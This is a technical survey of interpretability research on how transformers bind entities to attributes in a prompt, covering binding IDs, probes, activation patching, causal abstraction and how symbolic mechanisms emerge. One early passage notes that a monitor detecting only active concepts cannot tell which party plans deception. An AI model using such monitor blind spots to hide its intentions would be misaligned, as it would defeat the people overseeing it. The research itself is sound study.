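# Whether transformers keep facts from a prompt as separate, composable representations

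## What it means to bind facts, and how researchers test for it

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and almost all current ones use a design called the transformer. The prompt, the text a user supplies, often states several facts of the same kind, such as "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." A fact here is a statement in the prompt that links an entity, such as Bob, to an attribute, such as Thailand, or to another entity. To answer "Where does Bob live?" the model must represent that Thailand goes with Bob and France with Alice. Researchers use the term binding for representing which attribute or role belongs to which entity, beyond representing that all of them are present. How transformers bind facts, and whether the result is a set of separate pieces that the model can combine, are open questions in interpretability, the study of how neural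 networks work internally.

Suppose a model kept only a list of the concepts in a prompt: Alice, Bob, France, Thailand, living somewhere. "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." and "Alice lives in Thailand. Bob lives in France." would produce the same list. If asked where Alice lives, the model would therefore give the same answer for both prompts and be wrong for at least one. Adding vectors, the strings of numbers in which networks hold information, has the same problem. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which [2.0, −0.3] represents "dogs", [0.6, 1.8] represents "jump", and their sum, [2.6, 1.5], represents "dogs jump". But a sum ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same vector.

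The difference can matter for safety monitoring. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) compares "the model plans to deceive the user" with "the user plans to deceive the model". A monitor that detects which concepts are active in a network, but not who fills which role, cannot tell these sentences apart.

### Where the problem comes from

The term "binding" comes from the study of perception. The psychologist Anne Treisman held that the visual system registers features such as colour and shape separately, and that focused attention joins the features of each object. Without that attention, even healthy people can join features incorrectly, as Treisman explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*. In this error, called an "illusory conjunction", a person reports features that were on display but assigns them to the wrong object. Representing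 a prompt only as a list of concepts would lead to the same kind of error.

*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) used binding to challenge neural networks as theories of the mind. In its key example, a network represents the belief that John loves Mary as a set of features: John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient. Because the features include roles, this set differs from the one for Mary loving John. Adding the belief that Bill hates Sally brings the set to six features. But the same six also describe a world in which John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, because "Mary-as-patient" doesn't specify whether Mary is loved or hated. The network therefore needs a way to group features by fact, as well as label their roles.

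One repair is to use more specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply is that the number of basic features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. They also argued from what they called systematicity: nobody can think that John loves the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John, and the natural explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts. They concluded that the mind is not a neural network at the level of thought, though they granted that a network could implement a system of structured symbols. Much of the recent work on transformers asks whether training has produced something of the sort unprompted. (McCoy and colleagues argue that it has, in the form of tensor products, a way of pairing role vectors with the vectors that fill them.)

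Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, extended the issue to modern networks. In their example, a network is shown a red apple beside a green pear. If it has one unit for each colour and each shape, all four units are active, exactly as they would be for a green apple and a red pear. They attributed the difficulty to training, which fixes a network's weights and therefore most of the routes information can take, even though the features that belong together change from one input to the next. They split the problem into forming entities from raw input, keeping them apart, and using them to build new inferences. Text is already divided into words and sentences, so much of the first step is done in advance, and the parts that matter here are keeping facts apart and building on them.

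Large transformers can handle the two-person case. When Feng and Steinhardt put such questions to LLaMA-30b in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), it favoured the right country at least 99 percent of the time. The open questions are how it does this and how far the method generalises.

### What a transformer has to work with

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Some components of a layer work on one position at a time. Attention is the component that moves information between positions, so any account of binding has to include it.

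Attention works by matching. At position *i* the layer computes from the residual stream a query vector *q*ᵢ, and at each position *j* it computes a key *k*ⱼ and a value *v*ⱼ. It scores each key against the query, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

*a*ᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*), and the output at position *i* is Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ,

where *d* is the length of the key vectors. A close match between query and key thus copies that position's value into position *i*. For "Where does Bob live?", a query at the end of the question could match the key at "Thailand" and copy the country over. But then the key at "Thailand" must carry something that connects it with Bob and not with Alice. The rival accounts of binding are, to a large extent, rival accounts of what that something is.

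In the language models at issue, attention at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. Information about Bob can therefore reach the position of "Thailand", which comes later, but not the reverse. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) show in *Mixing Mechanisms* how this limits the possible mechanisms. In "Tim loves tea", attention cannot copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by finding a "Tim" that already has "tea" attached. Whatever mechanism the model uses, the result has to reach the last token of the question. The residual stream at that token just before the answer is called the query state.

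The model also holds facts from the prompt in a different place from facts it learned in training. The fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand is in the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. The fact that Bob lives in Thailand can only be in the activations, the vectors that the model computes for this prompt. Feng and Steinhardt's test prompt places Bob in "the capital city of Thailand" and asks for the city, so the model must get "Bangkok" from its weights and the link between Bob and Thailand from the prompt. Binding here means only the link that the prompt creates.

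### Three tests for "separate" and "composable"

Both words are loose, and it helps to replace them with things that an experimenter could check.

The weakest requirement is isolation, which means that editing one fact inside the model leaves the others unchanged. If researchers edit the fact about Bob so that the model answers "Kenya", the model should still answer "France" for Alice. A model that compressed the whole prompt into one blended summary would fail, because any edit to the summary would be likely to alter the other facts too.

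Recombination is a stricter test. An experimenter takes part of one stored fact and attaches it to part of another, and the model passes if it then behaves as if the prompt had stated the new combination. McCoy and colleagues give an example in which the model receives "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". They edit its internal representation to move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model continues as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

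A model could pass a test of isolation but fail a test of recombination. This would happen if it stored "Bob-in-Thailand" as a single unit, like the over-specific features that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. An experimenter could replace the whole unit without affecting Alice, but could not extract Thailand from it because Thailand would have no separate representation. The *RAVEL* benchmark tests for this problem. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), it checks whether an intervention separates an entity from its attribute or only moves an entangled bundle of features.

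Chaining is a different matter again. Here the result of looking up one fact serves to look up another. Take the prompt "Alice's brother is Bob. Carol's brother is Dan. Bob lives in Thailand. Dan lives in Peru." and the question "Where does Alice's brother live?" The answer takes two lookups, or hops. Bob, whom the question does not name, is the bridge entity between them. (The facts about Carol and Dan are there for a reason. Without them Thailand would be the only country in the prompt, and the model could get the answer right with no chaining at all.)

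A model that can freely recombine the parts of facts may still be unable to chain facts together. It has a fixed number of layers, and the first lookup might deliver "Bob" to the query state too late for any remaining layer to look up where Bob lives. Or "Bob" might arrive in a form that lets the model output the word but does not match any key. Neither problem arises if the model is allowed to write out its steps. Once it has written "Alice's brother is Bob", the bridge entity is an ordinary token in the text, and the second lookup starts from the first layer. Chaining is harder in latent reasoning, where the model reaches the answer without writing anything in between. "Composable" could mean either recombination or chaining, and evidence that a model can do one does not show that it can do the other.

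### Reading information out: probes

The simplest way to look for a bound fact is to train a classifier on the model's activations. A linear probe takes an activation vector *h* and computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*), where training sets the matrix *A* and the vector *b*. For the running example, a researcher would record activations over many prompts, some placing Bob in Thailand and others in France, and train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. Both kinds should contain the same words, arranged differently, or the probe can succeed by detecting only which country is mentioned.

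Dawlah and colleagues took such precautions by writing sets of four sentences in which the same entity is either the agent or the patient and comes either first or second, and by testing a linear probe on word pairs absent from its training data. The probe recovered the role almost perfectly from the residual stream in all three models they studied.

A high score is limited evidence about a model's representations, because a probe can learn the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, fixed across contexts, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can only memorise them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The table gives their figures for labelling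 parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer predicted random labels nearly as well, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate (96.6 percent) than those on the first but more selective (31.4).

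*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to this one. Giving each word a fixed label makes "love" always a noun or always a verb, which no real language task would do, and the ideal way to solve such a task is pure memorisation. The objection has some force for binding, where the main worry is position rather than memorised words. If Bob's fact always comes last, a probe that has only learned to report the last country will look like a binding probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in a similar problem. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a written chain of reasoning will succeed, and success varies with position in the chain, so one control shuffles the true labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes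 at the layers of main interest beat this control, which means that they had picked up something besides position.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, takes a probe's high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That seems fair, but a model may not use what it encodes. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues constructed a small network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no effect on the output. Something similar happens in trained language models. According to *Slot Machines* (2026), models represent the traits of the current entity and, in largely separate directions, those of the previous entity, but the record of the previous entity has only limited effects on what the model can do. A probe alone would not have revealed this limit. It may not last, since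 two models newer than those studied, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, can do a task that exposes it.

### Changing information: interventions

To find out whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers change it and check whether the answer changes. In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, they run the model on a source prompt and save an activation, then run the model on a base prompt with the saved activation in place of the matching one.

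Suppose the base prompt is "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." and the source prompt is "Carol lives in Peru. Dan lives in Kenya." A researcher saves the activations at "Kenya" at every layer and uses them to replace those at "Thailand". Following Feng and Steinhardt, the researcher holds the other activations of the base prompt at their original values, so that the model's answers depend on what this one position stores and not on how it affects later positions.

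| What the swapped position holds | Where does Bob live? | Where does Alice live? | Where does Dan live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the answer depends on | Thailand | France | a guess |
| The country, separable from the person | Kenya | France | a guess |
| Person and country as a sealed unit | a guess | France | Kenya |
| The entire prompt | a guess | a guess | Kenya |

The model could plausibly store "Dan" and "Kenya" as a sealed unit, since the position of "Kenya" can draw on information from "Dan". If the country were separable, it would pass the test for isolation and partly meet the one for recombination, because the model would now assign to Bob a country it had read in a sentence about Dan. Feng and Steinhardt found this pattern in LLaMA-30b.

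The same swap cannot show how the model finds the right country. The answer after the swap is Kenya whether the model looks for a tag shared by Bob and his country or for the country in the second sentence. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore build pairs of prompts on which rival hypotheses predict different answers, and swap the query state instead. Two facts allow too few possible answers for this, so the base here gains a third, "Carol lives in Peru", and its question becomes "Where does Carol live?" The source is "Bob lives in Kenya. Alice lives in Norway. Carol lives in Chile. Where does Alice live?" When the query state is moved from source to base at a given layer, the model should answer Thailand if the state carries the order of mention, here "second fact", and France if it carries the name Alice. If the model has already retrieved its answer by that layer, it should answer Norway,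 which the base never mentions. If the query state at that layer does not matter yet, the answer remains Peru. An abstract tag assigned in order of mention would also give Thailand, so separating tags from order takes a further experiment.

Swapping a whole vector changes everything in it at once. A mean intervention is meant to change one property only. Average the activations of the second attribute over many prompts, do the same for the first attribute, and subtract:

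Δ = E[*Z*(second attribute)] − E[*Z*(first attribute)].

The particular countries average out, leaving whatever distinguishes a country in the second fact from one in the first. If that difference ties countries to people, adding Δ at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should make the model place Alice in Thailand and Bob in France. Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ from 500 samples. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent, while random vectors of the same length left it at 98 percent or higher. This control is needed because a large enough push in any direction might confuse a model. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a version of the test that edits the query position. It estimates the average vectors on half of the entities and tests them on the other half, so that the edit cannot depend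 on particular names.

An edit that changes a model's answer may have acted on the last step before the output and left the stored fact unchanged. Dawlah and colleagues edited activations in a small part of the residual stream whose contents translate readily into words, pushing them along a direction fitted to role. In two of three models, this changed which entity the model named as the agent. But on their measure of binding itself, the push had no more effect than control pushes of equal strength. They conclude that the direction affects what the model reports about roles but is not what it uses to assign them.

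### Checking a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction extends these experiments from one piece of information to an entire proposed mechanism. The researcher writes the mechanism as a small algorithm with named variables, guesses which location in the network corresponds to each variable, and makes the same intervention on the algorithm and the network.

Geiger and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2021 with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes *S* = *x* + *y*, stores the result at some location *L*, and then adds *z*. On the input (1, 2, 3), this algorithm returns 6. If *S* is replaced with its value on (4, 5, 6), which is 9, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. If *L* holds *S*, then copying the activation at *L* from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) must also make the network return 12, and the network must match the algorithm in this way for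 every such pair of inputs. A network that adds *y* and *z* first also returns 6 on the original input, so ordinary input-output tests can't distinguish the two.

For binding, the variable might be "which fact does the question concern?", with the query state as its location. The order-of-mention algorithm then predicts the answer to every swap like the one with Alice and Norway, and the model either agrees or does not. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, as the share of interventions after which network and algorithm give the same output:

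IIA = E over interventions *i* of 1[output of network under *i* = output of algorithm under *i*].

If source and base are always the same prompt, the test only checks for agreement on ordinary inputs. When a variable is spread over many neurons, the researcher first rotates the activation space into new coordinates, then swaps one set of coordinates and rotates back.

In practice, scores usually fall between chance and perfect, and those in the middle are hard to interpret. An algorithm that matches the network in 70 percent of swaps could be roughly right everywhere, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on the rest. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) studies such partial fits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares five possible states of the computation: nothing summed yet, any one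 of the three pairs summed, or everything summed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a stricter comparison for binding. They check a proposed algorithm against the model's full distribution over next tokens, so an algorithm that gets the top answer right can still score lower if it gives the other candidates the wrong probabilities.

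## The view that each fact carries an abstract tag

For attention to retrieve Thailand when the question is about Bob, something at the position of "Thailand" has to connect it with Bob. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that this is an arbitrary tag, which they called a binding ID. In their account, the model puts one tag on Alice and France and another on Bob and Thailand, and it finds the answer by matching tags. The tag carries no information about Bob or Thailand except that they belong together.

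The evidence comes mainly from LLaMA and Pythia, two model families from 2023 that newer ones have long since overtaken. Feng and Steinhardt published it at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, and much later work on binding starts from it, including work that disputes it. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

1. For the *k*-th fact in the prompt, the model creates tag *k*, which does not depend on who or what the fact is about.
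2. At the entity's token, it stores the entity together with tag *k*.
3. At the attribute's token, it stores the attribute together with tag *k*.
4. To answer a question about an entity, it retrieves the attribute whose tag matches the entity's.

Nothing else in those activations is supposed to affect the answer. The simplest way to store two things in one vector is to add them, and Feng and Steinhardt proposed exactly that. If Γ(*a*, *k*) is the activation for attribute *a* in fact *k*, then

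Γ(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

where *f*(*a*) is a content vector, the same whenever the prompt mentions that attribute, and *b*(*k*) is the tag vector. Entities have a content vector and a tag vector of their own. The tag on "Bob" and the tag on "Thailand" therefore need not look alike as vectors, as long as the model has learned that they go together.

The proposal also fits the one-way flow of information in a transformer. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* that the activation at "Bob" cannot depend on the country that follows, but it can still hold a tag that a later token will share. A probe's failure to find Thailand at "Bob" is therefore not evidence that this position plays no part in the binding.

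### Swapping and moving the stored facts

Feng and Steinhardt derived two predictions from the mechanism and tested them on LLaMA-30b, using prompts in which two people live in the capitals of two countries.

The first prediction, called factorizability, is that each entity and each attribute has its own activations, which an experimenter can replace without disturbing the rest. The test swaps countries, as in the earlier example of interchange interventions, and also swaps people. Take "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand." as the base prompt and "Carol lives in Peru. Dan lives in Kenya." as the source. If the activations at "Carol" replace those at "Alice", the first slot holds Carol plus tag 1. A question about Carol should then get the answer for France, although neither prompt places her there. If the activations at "Peru" also replace those at "France", the model should associate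 Carol with Peru, and a question about Alice should have no good answer, because nothing in the edited prompt matches her.

The model's probabilities followed these predictions. With both swaps in place, its answers about the person who had been removed were spread almost evenly over the candidates. (One practical detail: LLaMA-30b stored the entity's binding information partly at the token after the name, so the swaps covered both tokens.)

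The second prediction, position independence, is that a fact's location shouldn't matter once the model has stored it. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt moved activations without changing them, which is possible because of the way these models represent position. Under rotary position embedding, a token's position is not part of what enters the residual stream. Each layer instead rotates the query and key vectors by an amount that depends on position, just before it compares them:

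score(*m*, *n*) = (*R*ₘ *W*_q *x*ₘ) · (*R*ₙ *W*_k *x*ₙ),

where *x*ₘ and *x*ₙ are the activations at positions *m* and *n*, *W*_q and *W*_k turn them into a query and a key, and *R*ₘ and *R*ₙ are the rotations. An experimenter who replaces *R*ₙ with the rotation for another position makes the activation appear to be there, with its contents intact.

Feng and Steinhardt moved the two countries, France and Thailand, one token at a time until they had swapped places, and did the same with the two people. If position alone carried the binding, the answers should have reversed. Moving the people made almost no difference, and moving the countries only made whichever country appeared later somewhat more likely, no matter whom the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias towards nearby text, which rotary embeddings are known to produce, and correct for it by subtracting each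 answer's median log-probability across all the questions. That seems reasonable, since a preference that is the same for Alice and Bob carries no information about who lives where.

The experiment is limited because it changes an activation's apparent position only when later tokens read it. By then, the model has already computed the activation, having processed France as part of the first fact.

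### Exchanging the tags alone

Whole-vector swaps replace content and tag together, whereas a mean intervention should change only the tag. The additive form shows why. In the difference between the average activations of the second country and the first, the content vectors cancel:

Δ = (E[*f*] + *b*(2)) − (E[*f*] + *b*(1)) = *b*(2) − *b*(1).

Adding Δ at "France" gives *f*(France) + *b*(1) + *b*(2) − *b*(1), which is *f*(France) + *b*(2). Subtracting it at "Thailand" gives *f*(Thailand) + *b*(1), so the two countries have swapped tags. Following the same steps with the average activations of people swaps Alice's and Bob's tags. The table gives the arithmetic and shows how often LLaMA-30b still favoured the pairing stated in the prompt.

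| | No edit | Countries trade tags | Countries and people trade tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + tag 1 | Alice + tag 1 | Alice + tag 2 |
| France | France + tag 1 | France + tag 2 | France + tag 2 |
| Bob | Bob + tag 2 | Bob + tag 2 | Bob + tag 1 |
| Thailand | Thailand + tag 2 | Thailand + tag 1 | Thailand + tag 1 |
| Predicted home of Alice | France | Thailand | France |
| Accuracy on the stated pairing, first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
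| Accuracy on the stated pairing, second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Swapping only the people's tags gave accuracies of 0.00 and 0.01. These scores compare two candidate answers, so an edit that only damaged the representation would have left accuracy near 0.5. Accuracy near zero means that the model consistently gave the other person's answer. In the last column, two edits that each reverse the answers cancel when combined. This is even stronger evidence, because the arithmetic requires the edits to cancel and damage would not produce that result. Random vectors left the answers almost unchanged, even when applied to both sides.

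The method can measure only the differences between tags, not the tags themselves, because adding the same vector to every *b*(*k*) and subtracting it from every *f*(*a*) leaves all the sums unchanged.

One of two further tests of this result requires the model to use the bound fact in a longer inference. The prompt says that Elizabeth lives in the capital city of France, the question adds that "the person living in Paris likes tan" along with similar statements about other cities, and the model has to name the colour Elizabeth likes. Feng and Steinhardt used the larger LLaMA-65b, which was right only 73 percent of the time about the first person and 79 percent about the second. A complete reversal would turn those figures into 27 and 21 percent. Swapping the countries' tags gave 25 and 28 percent, and swapping the tags of both the people and the countries restored accuracy to 71 and 77 percent.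 The model therefore used the edited binding in later steps much as it would have used a stated one.

The other experiment used statements with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". The model had to supply the name, the country or the hobby, given the other two. Swapping tags on one side reduced accuracy to 0.03 or less in every arrangement, and swapping them on both sides restored it to at least 0.99.

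### The space that tags occupy

The vectors that Feng and Steinhardt found behave more like points in a continuous space than like the fixed set of symbols that the word "tag" suggests.

They tested this in LLaMA-13b by making up tags of their own. First they subtracted the tag difference from the second fact, so that both facts had the same tag and the model could only guess. Then they added a new vector to each fact and checked whether the model could answer again. The new vectors were linear combinations of two measured differences, the one between tags 1 and 2 and the one between tags 1 and 3:

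*v* = η(*b*(2) − *b*(1)) + ν(*b*(3) − *b*(1)).

Feng and Steinhardt held one fact's vector fixed and varied η and ν for the other across a grid. Accuracy stayed near 50 percent when the two vectors were close together and was high when they were far apart, including at points between the original tags, at points well outside them, and for combinations with negative coefficients. The model had presumably never produced most of these vectors. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, compare tags by something like distance, but they did not look for such heads.

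If nearby tags are hard to tell apart, a prompt with many facts might crowd the space and cause the model to mix up the facts. Ravulapalli and Chadha give reasons for doubting that crowding is the main cause of errors. They listed increasing numbers of entity-task pairs in a prompt and noted the number at which recall fell below the midpoint between its single-pair level and chance. The median for this limit was 3 pairs for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Models with lower limits did tend to have more overlap between the vectors for different entities. But within seven models, overlap added almost nothing to predictions of individual errors once they accounted for the pair's position in the list. They measured overlap between whole entity vectors rather than between tags, so their results don't rule out the crowding hypothesis, though it lacks direct support.

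Their paper also warns against inferring mechanisms from recall curves. Suppose the model retains a fact with probability *s*, retrieves a retained fact with probability *a*, and otherwise guesses, with probability *c* of being right. Its recall is then *c* + (1 − *c*)*sa*. Poor storage with perfect access can therefore produce the same curve as perfect storage with poor access, and only studying the activations can distinguish them.

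### Where tags carry over, and where another method appears

If tags are abstract, tags taken from prompts about one subject should work in prompts about another. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt took prompts about three people in three capital cities and replaced the differences between the tags with differences they had measured on other tasks.

| Source of the tags | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
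| Same task | Alice lives in the capital city of France. | 0.88 |
| Reordered | Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively. | 0.87 |
| Foods | Alice likes eating the apple. | 0.80 |
| Coloured shapes | The square is green. | 0.71 |
| Biographies | About Alice: (a sentence implying an occupation) | 0.47 |
| No tags added | | 0.30 |
| Random vectors | | 0.31 |

With three candidates, chance is 0.33. The row for the reordered task is the most informative. In "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", each person shares a sentence with the matching country, so a tag might only mark which sentence a word is in. In the reordered version, both people come before both countries in a single sentence, and the tags work almost as well. The shapes result is also harder to explain by grammar, since the word given in the question is an adjective and the answer is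 a noun.

The evidence is weakest for the biographies task. The method assumes that each attribute sits at one token, but here each attribute is a whole sentence from which the model has to infer an occupation. Swapping the people's activations worked as predicted, but swapping the attributes' activations did not, because the swap replaced only the first token of a long description. The experiment doesn't show whether the model tags long attributes in a more spread-out way or handles them differently. Feng and Steinhardt claim that binding vectors "often transfer across tasks", and the qualifier "often" seems right.

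Edits that swapped tags worked better in larger models of both families, and only the larger models showed the mechanism clearly. Feng and Steinhardt saw this as a hopeful sign for interpretability because it means bigger networks can have tidier representations. They speculated that large models might be converging on common ways of representing things.

They also found a task where the mechanism does not apply. They asked tulu-13b, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, to classify a film review by answering with a letter. The options came before the review. One prompt listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive"; another listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". They copied activations from one prompt into the other, starting from the end of each option line and working backwards.

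Copying the last piece of the option word and the blank after it was enough to change the model's answer almost completely. The tag account does not predict this, because those tokens are identical in the two prompts and "Negative" comes first in both, so the content and the tag should be the same. The copied activations must have contained the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, in which the model stores the label at the option itself and needs no tag to connect them. In the tests for composability, the option and its letter look more like the sealed unit that passes a test of isolation and fails one of recombination.

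A later paper, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), divides multiple-choice answering into two stages. Models first select the winning option, then connect it to its letter near the point where they answer. This finding is about when models use the link, not how they store it, so it neither confirms nor undermines direct binding. According to both papers, multiple-choice labels are a poor model for facts about Alice and Bob.

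### Tags in newer models

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, extended the tag-trading experiment to four newer models from the Gemma and Llama families. Their prompts describe objects in boxes and then a swap of the contents of two boxes. They located a group of attention heads that direct the model to the right object, then estimated tag differences in those heads' query and key vectors. If the heads work by matching tags, changing the tag in either the query or the keys should send attention to the wrong fact. If the tag is changed in both, the two changes should cancel out.

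Gemma2-9B behaved roughly like this. Editing the query moved the heads' strongest attention to the other fact in 47 percent of cases, compared with 6 percent for random vectors. Editing the keys did so in 31 percent of cases, and editing both did so in only 12 percent. The pattern matches the one from 2023 but is much weaker. Some of the difference may come from the method, which altered only one group of heads.

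The other models fit the tag account less well. In Llama3.1-8B, editing the query had no effect (it worked in 6 percent of cases, against 12 percent for random vectors), while editing the keys worked in 36 percent. Editing both still worked in 27 percent, although the tag account predicts that the two edits cancel out. In Gemma3-12B, all the effects were small. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models share a strategy but implement it differently. A less generous reading is that the clean result holds in only one of the four models. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that a difference of averages will miss tags that the model stores non-additively.

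There is separate evidence that addition is only part of the story. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) varies two properties of a prompt, each with two settings, and splits the output of an attention layer into a part for each property and a part for their combination:

*h* = μ + *aA* + *bB* + *abI*, with *a* and *b* each +1 or −1.

If the network simply added the two properties, *I* would be zero. In binding tasks, *I*'s share of the variation grew between the shallow and middle layers, from 9 to 49 percent in GPT-2, from 22 to 82 percent in Qwen2.5, and from 9 to 65 percent in Llama3.2. For a comparison task about syntax, it stayed below 10 percent. This does not refute the 2023 arithmetic, because the two factors here are properties in the prompt and not a country and its tag. Matching tags might even produce a large *I*. But the result is a reason not to assume that a sum that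 describes a stored fact well also describes what the middle layers do with it.

Vision-language models also use something similar to tags. According to *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), they track which colour goes with which shape by using position in the image as an index that is independent of the objects' features. One set of attention heads computes the target object's position, and another uses that position to retrieve the object's features.

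### What leads a network to develop tags

Nobody designed LLaMA to use tags, so training must have produced them. To find out what about the training produced them, Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* Their experiments build on *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, an earlier study of abstract rules by Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025).

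Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B triples of arbitrary tokens. In some prompts the triples followed the rule ABA ("lamp fig lamp", "rope sun rope") and in others ABB ("lamp fig fig"). After two complete examples the model had to finish a third, and it succeeded 95 percent of the time. Because the words are arbitrary, word associations are no help. Yang and colleagues traced the solution to attention heads with three different functions:

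- Symbol abstraction heads work in the early layers, at the last token of each complete example. They find the earlier copy of that token and pass on where in the triple it stood, which amounts to labelling the token "A" or "B".
- Symbolic induction heads work in the middle layers, at the end of the prompt. They read the labels from the complete examples and predict which label comes next.
- Retrieval heads work in the later layers and convert the predicted label back into a word from the unfinished triple.

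The main evidence came from pairs of prompts such as "lamp fig lamp" and "fig lamp lamp", which end in the same word but with a different label. Copying activations from one prompt to the other changed the model's answer as expected from the labels. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all of the heads were removed. However, the labels were not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular word.

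"A" and "B" here work much like binding IDs, since each is a label without content that stands in for a word until the model uses the word again. Unlike binding IDs, however, the labels in this task reflect which tokens repeat, and in "Bob lives in Thailand" nothing repeats until the question.

Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on a version of this task with one complete example. They then exchanged the average activation for an ABA example with the one for an ABB example, and counted how often the network switched to the answer for the other rule. They call this proportion the flip rate. On the ABA/ABB task it depended heavily on how varied the training data was:

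- With 200 distinct training examples it was near 0 percent, and from 100,000 it was 100 percent.
- With a vocabulary of 50 tokens it was 0 percent, with 100 tokens 5 percent, and from 500 tokens close to 100 percent.
- With 100 tokens and ten rules in place of two, it rose from 5 to 95 percent.
- When every token could play either role it was 98 percent, and when each token only ever appeared as A or only ever as B it was near 0.

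The last comparison is the most telling because all of those networks did almost perfectly on new examples of the kind they had trained on. When the vocabulary was small, the networks that had seen tokens in fixed roles failed once Li and Webb reversed the roles. They had learned which tokens go where, which could not be seen from their good scores alone.

Architecture mattered much less. On the same ABA/ABB task, the flip rate was 100 percent for the standard transformer, for one with separate weights at each position, and for one whose queries, keys and values were identical. It averaged about 90 percent when a small network replaced the dot product in attention. A multilayer perceptron, which has fully connected layers and no attention, also reached 100 percent in all five runs.

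A separate task tests binding itself, with inputs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Here a flip means that the network outputs the other person's attribute. The standard transformer and the multilayer perceptron both had flip rates of 100 percent. The rate fell to 23 percent with a vocabulary of five tokens, which allows at most 800 different prompts, few enough for a network to memorise. It was at or near 100 percent with every larger vocabulary. When some tokens served only as entities and the rest only as attributes, the rate fell to 44 percent, a much smaller drop than on the ABA/ABB task.

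In ordinary text, names are nearly always the entities and countries nearly always the attributes, so prompts about where people live are closer to the condition that gave 44 percent than to the one that gave 100 percent. Natural text is far more varied in other ways, which may make up for these fixed roles.

These experiments are good evidence that varied data favours content-free labels over memorised associations, but weaker evidence that the labels are Feng and Steinhardt's tags. Li and Webb made their binding edit at the final token, where the network processes the question, and swapped the average for "the question is about the first pair" with the average for "the question is about the second pair". This edit changes which pair the network retrieves, but it does not show that the stored attribute carries a tag, whereas the edits at "France" and "Thailand" in LLaMA-30b did.

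Li and Webb also tested what the final token carries. The prompts "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" both have the answer "friendly". When Li and Webb took the output of certain first-layer heads at the last token of the first prompt and copied it into the second, the network shifted towards "tall". The copied output evidently encoded something like "first pair", which in the second prompt is Bob's.

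On the ABA/ABB task, the small networks also lacked two of the three kinds of attention head found in Llama3-70B. They had only symbol abstraction heads, and applied the rule by gradually rotating the representation at the last token until the right word was in the place the output is read from. How the multilayer perceptrons do the task is unknown.

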